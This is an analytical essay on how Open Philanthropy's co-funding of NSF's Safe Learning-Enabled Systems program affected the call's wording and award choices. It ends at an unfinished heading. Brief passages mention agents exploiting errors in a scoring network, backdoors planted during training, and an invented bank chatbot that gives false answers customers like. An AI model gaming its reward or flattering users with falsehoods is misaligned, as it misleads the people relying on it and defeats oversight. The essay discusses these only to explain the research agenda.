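# Philanthropic co-funding of government AI safety research programs as a check on agenda drift

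## Government grant programs, their drift, and the outside co-funder

In philanthropic co-funding of government research, a private foundation pays part of the cost of a grant program that a government agency runs. The agency publishes the call for proposals, organizes their review and signs the grants. The foundation, or co-funder, may get some say in return for its money. In AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, the main American case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a program that the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in 2023, partly funded by the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy.

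Besides providing money, a co-funder might be useful because it cares about the problem. Research programs can drift from the question that prompted them, and a co-funder might notice and object. Whether it could correct the drift depends on who makes which decisions inside the agency.

### How an NSF program runs

NSF is a federal agency that funds research, mostly at universities. It supplies about a quarter of federal research money to American colleges and universities, and made about 12,000 competitive awards in an average year. Those figures come from UIDP's *From Application to Award* (2023), a short guide by a membership organization of universities and companies.

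A program starts as an idea for a call for proposals. UIDP distinguishes ideas that come from the top, such as an administration priority, from ideas that staff pick up from papers, workshops and other contact with researchers. Staff then consider whether to bring in another agency, a company or a nonprofit as a partner. In an NSF "joint solicitation," a partner company can join discussions of the call's scientific scope before NSF publishes it.

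*Life as a NSF Program Director* (Fisher, 2011) describes a less orderly process from the inside. Doug Fisher, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, worked from 2007 to 2010 in one of the three NSF divisions that later ran SLES. Fisher writes that individual staff members' interests grow into calls through "negotiation and consensus building", and that the research community tempers or even drives those interests. In Fisher's hypothetical example, an influx of research joining computer vision to the study of human perception leads to a new program a couple of years later.

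The finished call is usually a solicitation, a public document that sets the research scope, available funding, eligibility rules and review criteria. NSF also posts looser "program descriptions", which rely on the agency's generic instructions, according to NSF's *Pre-Submission Information*. Texas A&M's *CPRA NSF Study Guide* (2025) notes that an administrative office, the Division of Institution and Award Support, clears funding opportunities. Researchers then have at least 90 days to respond, and NSF may return a proposal without review if it ignores the solicitation's instructions.

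In the next step, merit review, outside experts judge the proposals, singly or in panels. The program officer, a scientist on the agency's staff whom NSF also calls a program director, has the central role and picks the reviewers, usually three to ten under the rules NSF applied in the SLES years. Reviewers score every proposal on "intellectual merit," its potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts," its potential to benefit society. Neither of these standing criteria covers whether a project serves the program's particular purpose. That question comes up only if the solicitation adds its own criteria, as the SLES solicitation did, or if the program officer raises it.

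NSF program officers recommend which proposals to fund, with advice from reviewers. The agency tells applicants that uniformly "excellent" scores don't guarantee funding, because program officers also consider the whole portfolio, including different approaches to a question, capacity in a promising new area, "special program objectives", and what NSF already funds. Fisher calls the panel's advice the most important single factor, but also describes comparing proposals across several panels and balancing research areas with colleagues. Fisher had more worthy proposals than money, to the point of "genuine dismay". When that happens, the choice among good proposals determines the program's focus in practice, and the program officer has the most influence over that choice. The National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) endorsed this discretion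 and urged NSF to give program directors as much power as possible over building portfolios.

A division director normally gives the final scientific approval. The file then goes to a grants and agreements officer, who reviews its business, financial and policy aspects and is the only person who can commit the agency's money. NSF warns that this step can take longer when a private funder is involved.

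The lead researcher sends the program officer a report every year of the grant, then a final report and a public summary of outcomes within 120 days of its end. A missing report delays later payments and the researcher's other pending proposals. Fisher adds that program officers arrange site visits. This monitoring covers one project at a time, so someone who wanted to know where the whole program was heading would have to compare the reports.

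NSF has since loosened parts of the process. A memorandum to staff of 1 December 2025 (NSF, 2025) lowered the minimum from three reviews to two, let an internal review replace one of them in rare cases, and allowed program officers to recommend an award without a panel discussion. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) added the new minimum to the agency's public rules a week later. Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) reported that NSF managers also plan to cut the number of solicitations from more than 200 to 100 or fewer and make the remaining ones broader. Broader solicitations and lighter review both leave more to the program officer's judgment.

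Control of NSF has also shifted. The Trump administration eliminated the whole National Science Board in April 2026, according to *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026). In May the White House budget office proposed that political appointees approve grants and that agencies be free to end active ones when priorities change. NSF planned to align its own rules with that proposal but has backed away for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026). A foundation that joined an NSF program today would therefore deal with a somewhat different agency from the one that ran SLES.

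### What agenda drift is

Agenda drift occurs when a research program keeps its name but moves away from the problem it was created to address.

Suppose an agency starts a program called Safe Wells to help rural families find out cheaply whether their water contains arsenic. Staff want plenty of applicants, so they ask for "advances in the detection of contaminants in water". Most of the applicants build laboratory instruments, as do most of the reviewers, who give their best scores to the most sensitive instruments. Five years later, the program still has the same name and has funded some excellent chemistry, but no family can afford to use any of it.

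The program drifted without anyone breaking a rule or doing bad work. It moved a little when staff chose the wording, a little more when a certain kind of researcher applied, and again when reviewers used the standards of their own field. Each step looks reasonable to the person taking it, so an agency may have trouble seeing drift from the inside. Some movement is also healthy. If the researchers had discovered that arsenic was rare in those wells and lead was common, switching to lead would have served the families better than keeping to the original plan.

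### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and its funders

On 27 February 2023, NSF posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES, NSF 23-562), a solicitation for foundational research that would lead to learning-enabled systems whose safety developers can back with rigorous evidence. Such systems, which include self-driving cars and chatbots, have machine-learning components. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Proposals were due on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. NSF has since archived the solicitation.

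The solicitation describes the program as a partnership of NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the program's planned funding, for the agency to pass on to research projects.

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, researches causes, picks grants and advises donors on where to give. Its main funder has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, and that it had stayed separate from Good Ventures so that it could one day advise other donors too (Coefficient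 Giving, 2025). Many outsiders still took the two for one organization, which Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* calls "a fair assumption given where we started, but not quite true anymore".

The assumption was much closer to the truth in 2023. NSF named two partners in the call for SLES proposals, but Open Philanthropy did the research and recommended the grants while the other partner supplied most of the money, so the program probably had only one outside point of view. Open Philanthropy is therefore the co-funder whose influence matters here.

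SLES also had only one solicitation and two rounds of awards, so it had little time to change from year to year as Safe Wells did. Any drift would have to show up between what the funders wanted and what the solicitation asked for, between the solicitation and the awards, or between the awards and the resulting papers.

### The argument that a co-funder checks drift

Spelled out, the case for co-funding as a check needs five premises:

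1. Left alone, the agency would let the program drift.
2. The co-funder holds steadily to the program's purpose.
3. The co-funder has a means of influence at the stage where the drift occurs.
4. The co-funder uses that means.
5. The funded work changes as a result.

All five have to hold. They can fail in quite different ways, though, and some failures are worse than others.

If the agency would have stayed on course by itself, the co-funder is harmless but unnecessary as a check, though its money may still be welcome. There is some reason to expect drift at NSF. In Fisher's account, the agency responds to what researchers are already submitting. A small program on a new subject also has to recruit its applicants from older, larger fields. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, lists SLES under "trustworthy AI" with an NSF program on fairness. It estimates that NSF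 spends around $20 million a year on programs of this sort and nearly $800 million on AI research as a whole, so about forty times as much money is available for neighboring topics. These incentives make drift plausible but don't show that any occurred, and Fisher was writing about other programs more than a decade before SLES. A tightly written solicitation can also keep a program on its subject without outside help.

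A co-funder that does not hold to the program's purpose is a more serious problem, because it could cause the program to drift. Foundations change their staff, their strategies and their donors. Coefficient Giving says its mission is the same under its new name, but it has also turned its program areas into funds that other donors can support.

A co-funder can satisfy the premise about means of influence and still have that influence at the wrong stage. In the Safe Wells story, a foundation with a seat on the review panel would have arrived too late, because the call's loose wording had already attracted the instrument builders. A foundation that helped write the call but had no part in the review would have missed what the reviewers did with it. In SLES, the partners could watch the review, but NSF kept the decisions on awards. So it matters a great deal whether the important choices were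 made before the review or during it.

It is hard to observe whether a co-funder uses its influence. Agency staff who know that the co-funder could stop paying may try to please it even if it never complains. If no objections are recorded, the co-funder may have been passive, the agency may have anticipated its wishes, or the two may have agreed.

The last premise is a claim about what would have happened without the co-funder. NSF ran SLES only once, with the co-funder, so there is no comparison case. The forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which announced the call on the website LessWrong, thanked Open Philanthropy for support that was "essential to creating this opportunity". If that is right, the $5 million had a large effect, because it helped create a $20 million program. But it could have done so and still had no effect on whether the program stayed on its subject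 afterwards.

The later sections test these premises against what NSF and its partners did, beginning with the wording of the call.

### Two yardsticks

Judging whether a program has drifted requires knowing its purpose, and the funders of SLES may have had different purposes. NSF wrote in the solicitation that the program "builds on the joint goals" of the three partners, which leaves open how far those goals overlapped. A funded project can therefore be measured by its fit to the call, meaning whether it does what the solicitation asked for, or by its fit to the co-funder's purpose, meaning whether it bears on what the co-funder meant to address. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so for SLES the second measure is whether a project bears on those risks.

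These tests can give opposite results for the same award. In the first round, NSF funded a University of Virginia project called CRASH. Its researchers look for rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make existing autonomous vehicle software fail, then improve the software to prevent a repeat. The project easily meets the terms of the call, because NSF had listed autonomous systems among the domains it wanted to cover and had asked for resilience to extreme events.

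CRASH seems to do little about the risks of advanced AI. A car that misjudges an odd situation at a junction can kill people, and preventing this is worth public money, but Open Philanthropy entered the field because it was worried about AI systems much more capable than driving software. In the same round, NSF announced a Harvard University project that plausibly meets both standards. It seeks theoretical assurances that generative AI, the kind that powers ChatGPT, will not stray from its intended behavior.

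A defender of CRASH could reply that an automated search for rare failures is a general technique that someone might later apply to a language model. This reply has some force, though how much depends on whether anyone does so. In its description of the grant, Open Philanthropy refers to research on how "to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems", which also helps the defender because the software in a self-driving car is a machine learning system. The co-funder's purpose is therefore somewhat unclear, since the name of the focus area is narrower than the description of the grant.

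Even if CRASH does nothing about advanced AI, whether SLES has drifted depends on what the program was for. If the solicitation states its purpose, SLES has not drifted, because NSF asked for this kind of work and got it. If its purpose was to address Open Philanthropy's concern, the drift was complete before the first proposal arrived, because the call itself welcomed work on self-driving cars. But NSF may never have shared that narrower concern, in which case nothing drifted and two funders with different aims paid for one program. Calling the award drift therefore means siding with the co-funder about the program's purpose. The premise that a co-funder "holds steadily to the program's purpose" has the same problem, because Open Philanthropy could hold steadily to a purpose that NSF never shared.

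## Whether the co-funder shaped the wording of the call

Open Philanthropy's earliest chance to influence SLES came while NSF was drafting the call. The text NSF published in February 2023 combines terms from research on the risks of advanced AI with terms from the engineering of vehicles, aircraft and robots. Comparing it with older documents gives some idea of where each passage came from and what kind of researcher it was likely to attract.

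### Passages that echo AI safety research

Much of the introduction to NSF's call resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), in places very closely. The paper sorts the field's open problems into four groups. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, and monitoring research helps people notice them. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue what people value. Systemic safety research concerns the surroundings in which a system runs, such as its exposure to cyberattacks.

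| Topic | NSF's call | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why safety matters now | AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and work "in high-stakes settings" | Machine learning systems "are rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities", and more of them operate "in high-stakes settings" |
| Ordinary testing | Developers test "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set", which gives only "static coverage" | Developers test "pointwise using specific cases", which does little for "completeness and coverage" |
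| Surprises | Safety requires resilience to "unknown unknowns" | Systems are "brittle in the face of real-world complexity and unknown unknowns" |
| Skilled failures | "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "competent errors", in which agents "misgeneralize and execute wrong routines" |
| Overconfidence | "unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" | Poor calibration "on testing data that is unlike the training data" |
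| Hidden behavior | Inspecting a model's internal logic "to identify unexpected behavior" | Monitoring to "discover unexpected model functionality" |

Some of these matches are weak evidence of borrowing. Engineers used the phrase "unknown unknowns" long before neural network safety became a concern, and almost any text on machine learning safety will mention overconfidence. The opening sentences are harder to explain as coincidence, because both documents begin with the same three observations in the same order. "Pointwise" is also an unusual word for ordinary testing, and in both texts a complaint about coverage follows it. Whoever drafted those passages had almost certainly read the paper, or something based on it.

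The call's second sentence lists robustness and monitoring as what safety requires beyond better accuracy. It doesn't list alignment, which the call reflects mainly in the phrase about unintended objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a competent error with a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. A far more capable system that failed in the same way could skillfully carry out a long plan toward an end nobody chose, which is a central worry about advanced AI.

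But NSF put that phrase in the introduction, in a list of undesirable behaviors. Further down, the call gives examples of the notions of safety that a proposal might address: robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare but severe events, safe generalization to new domains, and reliability under human error. The list is open-ended, so a project on unintended objectives was eligible, but no applicant had to address them. Other alignment topics from the paper, such as value learning (getting a system to learn what people care about) and proxy gaming (scoring well on a flawed measure of success), do not appear in the call.

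The call more clearly invited interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models. NSF wrote that safety "may further require" reverse-engineering a model "in some instances", because black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can miss unexpected behavior. Learning-enabled systems, as NSF used the term, also included "foundational learning-based systems that may be subsequently applied in many downstream domains", which describes large language models without naming them. Researchers who study chatbots depended on this sentence because the domains NSF named were ones like medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines.

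The call does not mention human extinction or loss of control over AI, but this does not show that NSF removed such language. The vocabulary of the 2021 paper already suited an agency like NSF before any negotiation began. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

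### The exclusion of safety gained through accuracy

NSF declared several kinds of proposal out of scope. Two exclusions only keep out machine learning projects with no safety content. Another goes further and excludes projects whose safety gains come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had set out the reasoning eight months earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at spotting unfamiliar images, so a researcher can improve a safety score just by building a more accurate classifier. That gain would probably have come anyway as the field advanced, and the extra ability may bring new dangers.

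Suppose a classifier is right 75 percent of the time and catches 80 percent of unfamiliar images. One method raises the catch rate to 90 percent without changing accuracy. A second method does the same but also raises accuracy to 85 percent. Both teams can report the same safety gain, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would say that the second method has a "capabilities externality", an increase in general ability whose effect on overall safety is unclear. They recommend that safety researchers measure this side effect and show that safety has improved relative to ability. More cautious researchers should try to leave general ability roughly unchanged.

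The idea was circulating among AI safety researchers when NSF wrote its exclusion. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), which appeared a month before the call, has a checklist on the balance between safety and capabilities that includes the question of whether the work advances safety "along with, or as a consequence of, advancing other capabilities". NSF's phrase about downstream effects is similar.

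The LessWrong announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described research with high capabilities externalities as "explicitly out of scope". One commenter disagreed, reading NSF's exclusion as covering only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. The commenter didn't think it was clear that NSF had also excluded work that improves a model's situational awareness, or work on tools for understanding models when those tools turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

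The commenter is right about the text. NSF asks how a project produces its safety gain, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika also count whatever else the project produces. A training method that directly improved a model's calibration and also halved the cost of training would pass NSF's test despite a very large externality. NSF even invites methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic" a few paragraphs before the exclusion. If Open Philanthropy wanted the program to avoid speeding up AI progress, it got a much weaker clause than it could have taken from the literature.

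The exclusion is better suited to a more ordinary problem, researchers relabeling what they already do. In the Safe Wells example, a sentence ruling out proposals for more sensitive laboratory instruments would have turned away most of the chemists. Here the exclusion needed to keep out general machine learning work with "safety" added to the title. The clause benefits researchers who build anomaly detectors or improve calibration without changing accuracy, and it gives reviewers grounds to reject their competitors. Its effect depends on how strictly reviewers read the word "primarily".

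The wording of the exclusion suggests the influence of AI safety researchers, but NSF may have wanted a similar exclusion for its own reasons. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions behind SLES, told Federal News Network about an existing program called Robust Intelligence for work on the core algorithms of AI. Since ordinary machine learning proposals could already go there, NSF staff had good reason to keep them out of a small new program.

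### Passages from control engineering and formal verification

The term "learning-enabled" in the NSF program's name comes from a different field, the safety of autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles and drones. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, announced a program on the safety of learning-enabled autonomous systems. The program page, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behavior depends on knowledge it acquires and updates through learning. A learning-enabled cyber-physical system combines computing with physical machinery and contains at least one such component. NSF's definition of a learning-enabled system is nearly the same but omits the machinery.

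DARPA (2017) also argued that comparing a driverless car's accident rate with that of human drivers could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation is cheaper but gives little confidence about rare, severe events. It therefore asked for tools that supply "foundational evidence" that a system meets its developers' stated goals for performance and safety. The SLES call likewise requires anyone who claims that a system is safe to state a precise specification and supply "rigorous evidence" that the system meets it.

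This way of thinking comes easily to researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that a program or machine meets a specification, and to control theorists, who design the rules machines use to steer and correct themselves. NSF accommodated other researchers by acknowledging that proving a learned component safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", and by allowing applicants to rely on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. Without that wording, it would have been very hard to apply with a project on a large neural network.

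The two traditions overlap more than their different terms suggest. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which developers make a provisional case for safety at the design stage and keep checking and revising it while the system runs. So NSF's request for monitoring during deployment could have come from DARPA's program as easily as from the 2021 paper, as could its interest in rare, extreme events.

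The form of the proposals seems to be NSF's own work, since NSF had for years asked for something similar in its cyber-physical systems program. NSF's 2017 call, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, put new emphasis on verification for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation* offered support for testing general principles "via prototypes and testbeds". In 2021 NSF required applicants to the program to include a labeled subsection on their research focus and an "Evaluation/Experimentation Plan" with metrics for success.

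NSF made SLES applicants include four labeled sections:

- **Components** describes the parts of the system and explains why they suit it.
- **Rationale** states in plain language what end-to-end safety means for the whole system and why it is critical.
- **Safety Plan** gives the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, along with a technique for establishing how far it has the safety properties.
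- **Validation** explains how the team will test that technique through simulation, prototypes and real systems, which may be scaled-down versions.

NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of these sections, and reviewers used the same four headings as extra criteria. Teams asking for more than $800,000 also had to plan an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. The passages on unintended objectives and on looking inside models described the problem but required nothing of applicants. Apart from the accuracy exclusion, the call stated its requirements in the language of engineering and used the language of AI safety research only for work that applicants could choose to do.

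Open Philanthropy described its own grant as support for finding ways to "guarantee" safety. It may have wanted precise specifications and hard evidence as much as NSF did, so NSF did not necessarily impose the engineering requirements on a reluctant partner.

### The exclusion of security research

NSF also ruled out research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". This exclusion is the strongest sign that nobody simply copied the call from the AI safety literature, where Hendrycks and colleagues treat resistance to attackers as half of robustness research. They also include work on backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later.

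The exclusion also affects alignment. Developers sometimes train an AI agent to get high scores from a neural network that rates its behavior. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this rewards the agent for exploiting any errors in the scoring network, much as an attacker would, so they want scoring networks that can withstand such exploitation. NSF did not define "adversaries", so a proposal on this problem might have been acceptable if it avoided the language of computer security, but a cautious applicant could easily have concluded that the topic was off limits.

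NSF most likely made the exclusion to keep SLES from duplicating its other programs. Littman told Federal News Network that the agency had set up many other programs for particular problems in AI and computer security. The exclusion favored researchers who deal with accidents, bad weather and unfamiliar conditions over those who deal with hackers. It therefore helped control engineers more than people working on chatbots, where deliberate misuse is a large part of the problem.

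Researchers in the program did not treat the boundary as permanent. Rajeev Alur organized an NSF workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for SLES grantees and other researchers, and one of its four working groups covered attacks and defenses (*Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

### How two proposals would fill the four sections

Two invented proposals show how the required sections worked. In the first, a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions about loans. Training rewarded answers that customers rated highly, so the model may give false answers that customers like. An interpretability team wants to detect such answers from the model's internal activity. In the second, a control team wants to keep a warehouse robot from hitting people.

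| Section | Interpretability team | Robot-control team |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The language model and a monitor that reads its internal activity. Customers phrase questions in too many ways for a fixed menu. | A neural network that locates people in camera images, and a conventional controller that steers and brakes. Hand-written rules are poor at recognizing people. |
| Rationale | The bank should not send customers welcome but false answers, which could lead them into debts they cannot repay. The monitor must catch 95 percent of them. | While it is moving, the robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from everyone, because a collision could injure someone. |
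| Safety Plan | The bank does not retrain the model, and false answers leave the same internal traces in real use as in the team's examples. Software compares the monitor's warnings with the actual loan terms. | People walk no faster than 2 meters a second, the robot stops within half a second and 0.4 meters, and the camera errs by at most 0.1 meters. Software calculates when to brake. |
| Validation | The team trains copies of the model to give known false answers, checks whether the monitor catches them, then tests the bank's own model. | The team simulates crowded aisles, drives a small robot, then drives the real one. |

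The robot team can derive its guarantee from its assumptions. The robot needs half a second to stop. In that time, a person walking toward it at 2 meters a second covers 1 meter, and the robot travels 0.4 meters. Adding the camera error of 0.1 meters and the required gap of 0.5 meters gives 2 meters, so the robot must brake whenever the camera places someone closer than that. A reviewer can check the sum and argue about each assumption. If workers ride scooters in the warehouse, the assumed speed of 2 meters a second is too low.

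The interpretability team has no equivalent calculation. In its Safety Plan, the team assumes that the model's internal traces look the same in real use as in the examples, which is roughly what the research is supposed to find out. The team can still report how often the monitor succeeds, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend planting known flaws to test a detector. NSF accepted empirical evidence as well as proof, so this proposal meets the rules, but it looks weaker beside the robot proposal.

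A more exploratory interpretability project would have had more difficulty. Someone who wants to reverse-engineer a model to see what is in it cannot say in advance which safety property the work will establish. In its introduction, NSF invites the search for "unexpected behavior", but the required sections assume that applicants already know what they want to guarantee. An applicant could get around this by specifying the performance of the search method, as the bank team does, but that would make the project narrower.

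The requirement to experiment on an actual system favors control engineers less than it appears to. A team can experiment on a real language model using only computers, while the robot team needs a robot and a warehouse. The rule most disadvantages theorists in either field, who would have to find a partner with a working system or apply for a smaller grant. Even the smaller projects had to include a validation plan.

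### Who took part in the negotiation

According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, NSF announced the program "after a year of negotiation". That would put the start of the talks in early 2022, a few months after the 2021 paper appeared. The announcement does not name the negotiators. It quotes the passages its author thought readers would care about, on the internal logic of models, monitoring, and safety gained through accuracy. All three use the vocabulary of AI safety research. The announcement does not mention the required sections.

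A third organization, the Center for AI Safety (2023), wrote in a newsletter reviewing the year that it "helped initiate and advise" NSF's $20 million fund. Hendrycks directs the Center, a nonprofit. The newsletter ends with an appeal for donations, so the Center had a reason to present its contribution favorably. But its claim fits the text of the call well. If the lead author of the 2021 paper was advising NSF, or passing drafts to someone who was, that would explain why the opening sentences match.

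Hendrycks had ties to both funders. The acknowledgments of the 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika list an NSF graduate fellowship and an Open Philanthropy fellowship in AI. Good Ventures' grant record, *Center for AI Safety* (2023), shows that Open Philanthropy recommended $4,025,729 in general support for the Center in April 2023, after earlier support in November 2022. So Open Philanthropy was helping to fund both the program and the organization advising on it.

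That could make the Center a channel for the co-funder's influence, but general support is not payment for a particular task, and no public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy told the Center what to say. The word "initiate" suggests that the Center may instead have had the idea itself and then looked for a foundation whose money would interest NSF. In that case, the co-funder's main contribution was to get NSF to consider someone else's wording.

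In one list of its own academic grantees, Open Philanthropy named researchers at Columbia, Stanford, Berkeley and other universities under the heading "Truthful and honest AI". The SLES call does not mention truthful or honest AI. Either Open Philanthropy did not press for its usual topics, or it pressed and NSF declined, or it thought the call's broader language covered them.

People closer to NSF describe the program's origins differently. *Science of Safe AI* calls the need for safe autonomous systems in control and robotics the "catalyst" for SLES. Littman and two of the four program officers named in the call attended the workshop that led to the report, so they probably did not find this description absurd. But Alur and the other contributors wrote two years after the call, when most of the program's grantees came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. They may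 have inferred the program's origins from who was at the workshop.

Littman's explanation to Federal News Network is also closer to DARPA's language than to the Center for AI Safety's. Littman compared the program to the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes, and asked how software can remain safe while it "continues to adapt to the data that it's given". The article mentions neither Open Philanthropy nor the risks of advanced AI. This is weak evidence, because an official who cared about those risks could still use the bridge comparison in a short interview for a general audience of federal employees.

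NSF repeated the call's most alignment-like phrase, "competently achieving unintended objectives", in the public notice for its webinar on SLES, where it offered to answer researchers' questions. NSF has not posted a recording or a list of questions and answers with the notice. Those answers would have shown how staff interpreted the call's vaguer passages when an applicant asked about a borderline project.

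NSF's claim that the program builds on the partners' "joint goals" is compatible with all these accounts. Staff in an engineering-minded division could have wanted safer robots, the Center could have wanted academics to take up its research agenda, and both could have endorsed the same text.

### What the resemblance cannot establish

If the opening sentence of the call came from the 2021 paper, it could have reached NSF in at least three ways. Hendrycks or a colleague could have supplied a draft, Open Philanthropy's staff could have recommended the paper during the negotiation, or a program officer could have found the paper independently, since it was public and addressed to academics. Only the second would be direct influence by the co-funder. The Center's account makes the first the most likely, but people who draft a call also borrow from each other, and all three could have happened.

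Without the $5 million, NSF might have published no call at all, as the announcement's thanks to Open Philanthropy imply. It might have published a smaller call on autonomous vehicles and robots. Or it might have used much the same words, because staff found the 2021 paper persuasive. The co-funder would have made a large difference to the wording in the second case and almost none in the third, but the published text would be the same in both.

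Emphasis can also change for reasons unrelated to either partner. When NSF announced the first awards, it restated the program's objective and added "autonomous and generative AI technologies". The original call does not mention generative AI. ChatGPT had made the subject famous by then, so NSF had little need for a foundation to suggest it. Someone who read only the later description might have credited Open Philanthropy with the addition.

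The largest gap in the evidence concerns unsuccessful requests. Open Philanthropy might have objected to the exclusion of security research, asked for a required section on unintended objectives, or wanted the stricter test for capabilities externalities, but the finished call would not show requests that failed. It also would not show any bad idea from NSF that Open Philanthropy managed to stop, which would be the best evidence that co-funding works as a check.

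Earlier drafts, the agreement between NSF and its partners, and their correspondence could show who shaped the wording, but none of them is public. From the public record, it seems most likely that people around the Center for AI Safety influenced the description of the problem, NSF staff designed the requirements from familiar models, and Open Philanthropy's money helped bring the two together. It is not known whether Open Philanthropy asked for more on alignment and was refused, or never asked.

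## Whether the co-funder shaped the choice of awards

The SLES call allowed research on both chatbots and warehouse robots, so the choice among proposals would determine how much of the program dealt with advanced AI. NSF kept that choice, stating in the call that it would "manage and conduct the peer review process" and "make award decisions", while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would "only observe". The two philanthropies could see proposals and review information, such as panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names.

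NSF also barred the philanthropies' employees from taking part in proposals as unpaid collaborators, through letters of support or "via any other means". It would share information from grantees' annual and final reports with both partners. Grantees had to acknowledge the partners' support in their publications, and NSF's sample wording describes that support as "funds provided to the National Science Foundation". This suggests that NSF pooled the money, in which case Open Philanthropy could not direct its $5 million to the projects it preferred.

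The published terms give the partners no right to rank proposals, recommend reviewers or veto an award. Their private agreement with NSF may give them more rights, but it could hardly have given them a vote without contradicting what NSF told applicants.

### What an observer could do at each step

Open Philanthropy could have influenced who applied. The ban on taking part in proposals probably ruled out helping to write one, but it covered only employees. Researchers with Open Philanthropy grants were free to apply, and nothing in the call stopped Open Philanthropy's staff from telling suitable people about it. Nobody could add proposals after the deadline. An observer could read the proposals and learn before any outsider whether the call had attracted people who study advanced AI or mostly people who work on vehicles and robots.

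The program officer chose the reviewers. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid, though the program officer could ignore these requests. The partners had no equivalent right. A program officer who knew little about interpretability might still have phoned Open Philanthropy to ask who could judge it well, and the answer could have changed the result without anyone casting a vote. It is debatable whether giving that answer would still count as only observing.

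NSF did not specify whether observing meant sitting in on panels or just reading the paperwork. This matters because an observer in the room would see who was on the panel and hear the discussion, while the paperwork would contain only a summary and some anonymous reviews.

Suppose the panel prefers the warehouse robot team to the bank's interpretability team because only the robot team can show a calculation. An observer could read that reason in the panel summary and, if it came up for every interpretability proposal, see how the program was drifting. The public list of awards would not show this because it leaves out the losing proposals. But the observer had no standing to answer a mistaken criticism or to remind the panelists that NSF had also invited research on the internal logic of models.

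Panelists might behave differently if they know a funder is watching. Some AI researchers hope for an Open Philanthropy grant, which gives them a reason to seem sympathetic to its concerns. Others might resent the scrutiny and become less sympathetic. No public evidence shows either effect in SLES, or whether anyone from Open Philanthropy attended a panel.

Any input from the co-funder would have mattered most when the program officer drew up the recommendations. NSF planned to fund at most five smaller and four larger projects after each deadline, so good proposals were likely to compete for the last places. With four robot projects already on the list, a program officer trying to balance the portfolio would have had a sound reason to prefer the bank team.

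Someone who had read all the proposals and reviews could make that argument well. The program officer might have anticipated it, since NSF might want the partner's money again. But the call gave the partners no formal opportunity to make it. NSF's examples of what the partners could see also don't include the program officer's written analysis, so the partners might have learned that the bank team had lost but not why.

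The division director and the grants officer acted next, and the observers could only wait for the outcome.

The annual reports came too late to help with selection, because the partners could not have counted on any from the first round before researchers applied to the second. Each report is due 90 days before the end of a budget period, so the first report on a grant with yearly periods is due after about nine months. First-round proposals were due on 26 May 2023. Even if NSF had started a grant the next day, its first report would not have been due until late February 2024, almost six weeks after the final second-round deadline of 16 January.

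The first-round reviews would have been more useful. NSF aims to tell applicants the result within six months, which meant by late November 2023. Open Philanthropy could then have told NSF what it thought had gone wrong before the second panels met. But NSF ran both rounds under the same call, so any correction would have depended on program officers choosing different reviewers or balancing the portfolio differently.

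Open Philanthropy makes its own grants, so access to the losing proposals might also have let it fund a promising project that NSF had declined. NSF did not address this possibility in the call, and applicants who had sent their ideas to a government agency might have objected. Funding the bank team this way would not have corrected the program, because SLES would still have funded the robot.

### The terms NSF gave other co-funders

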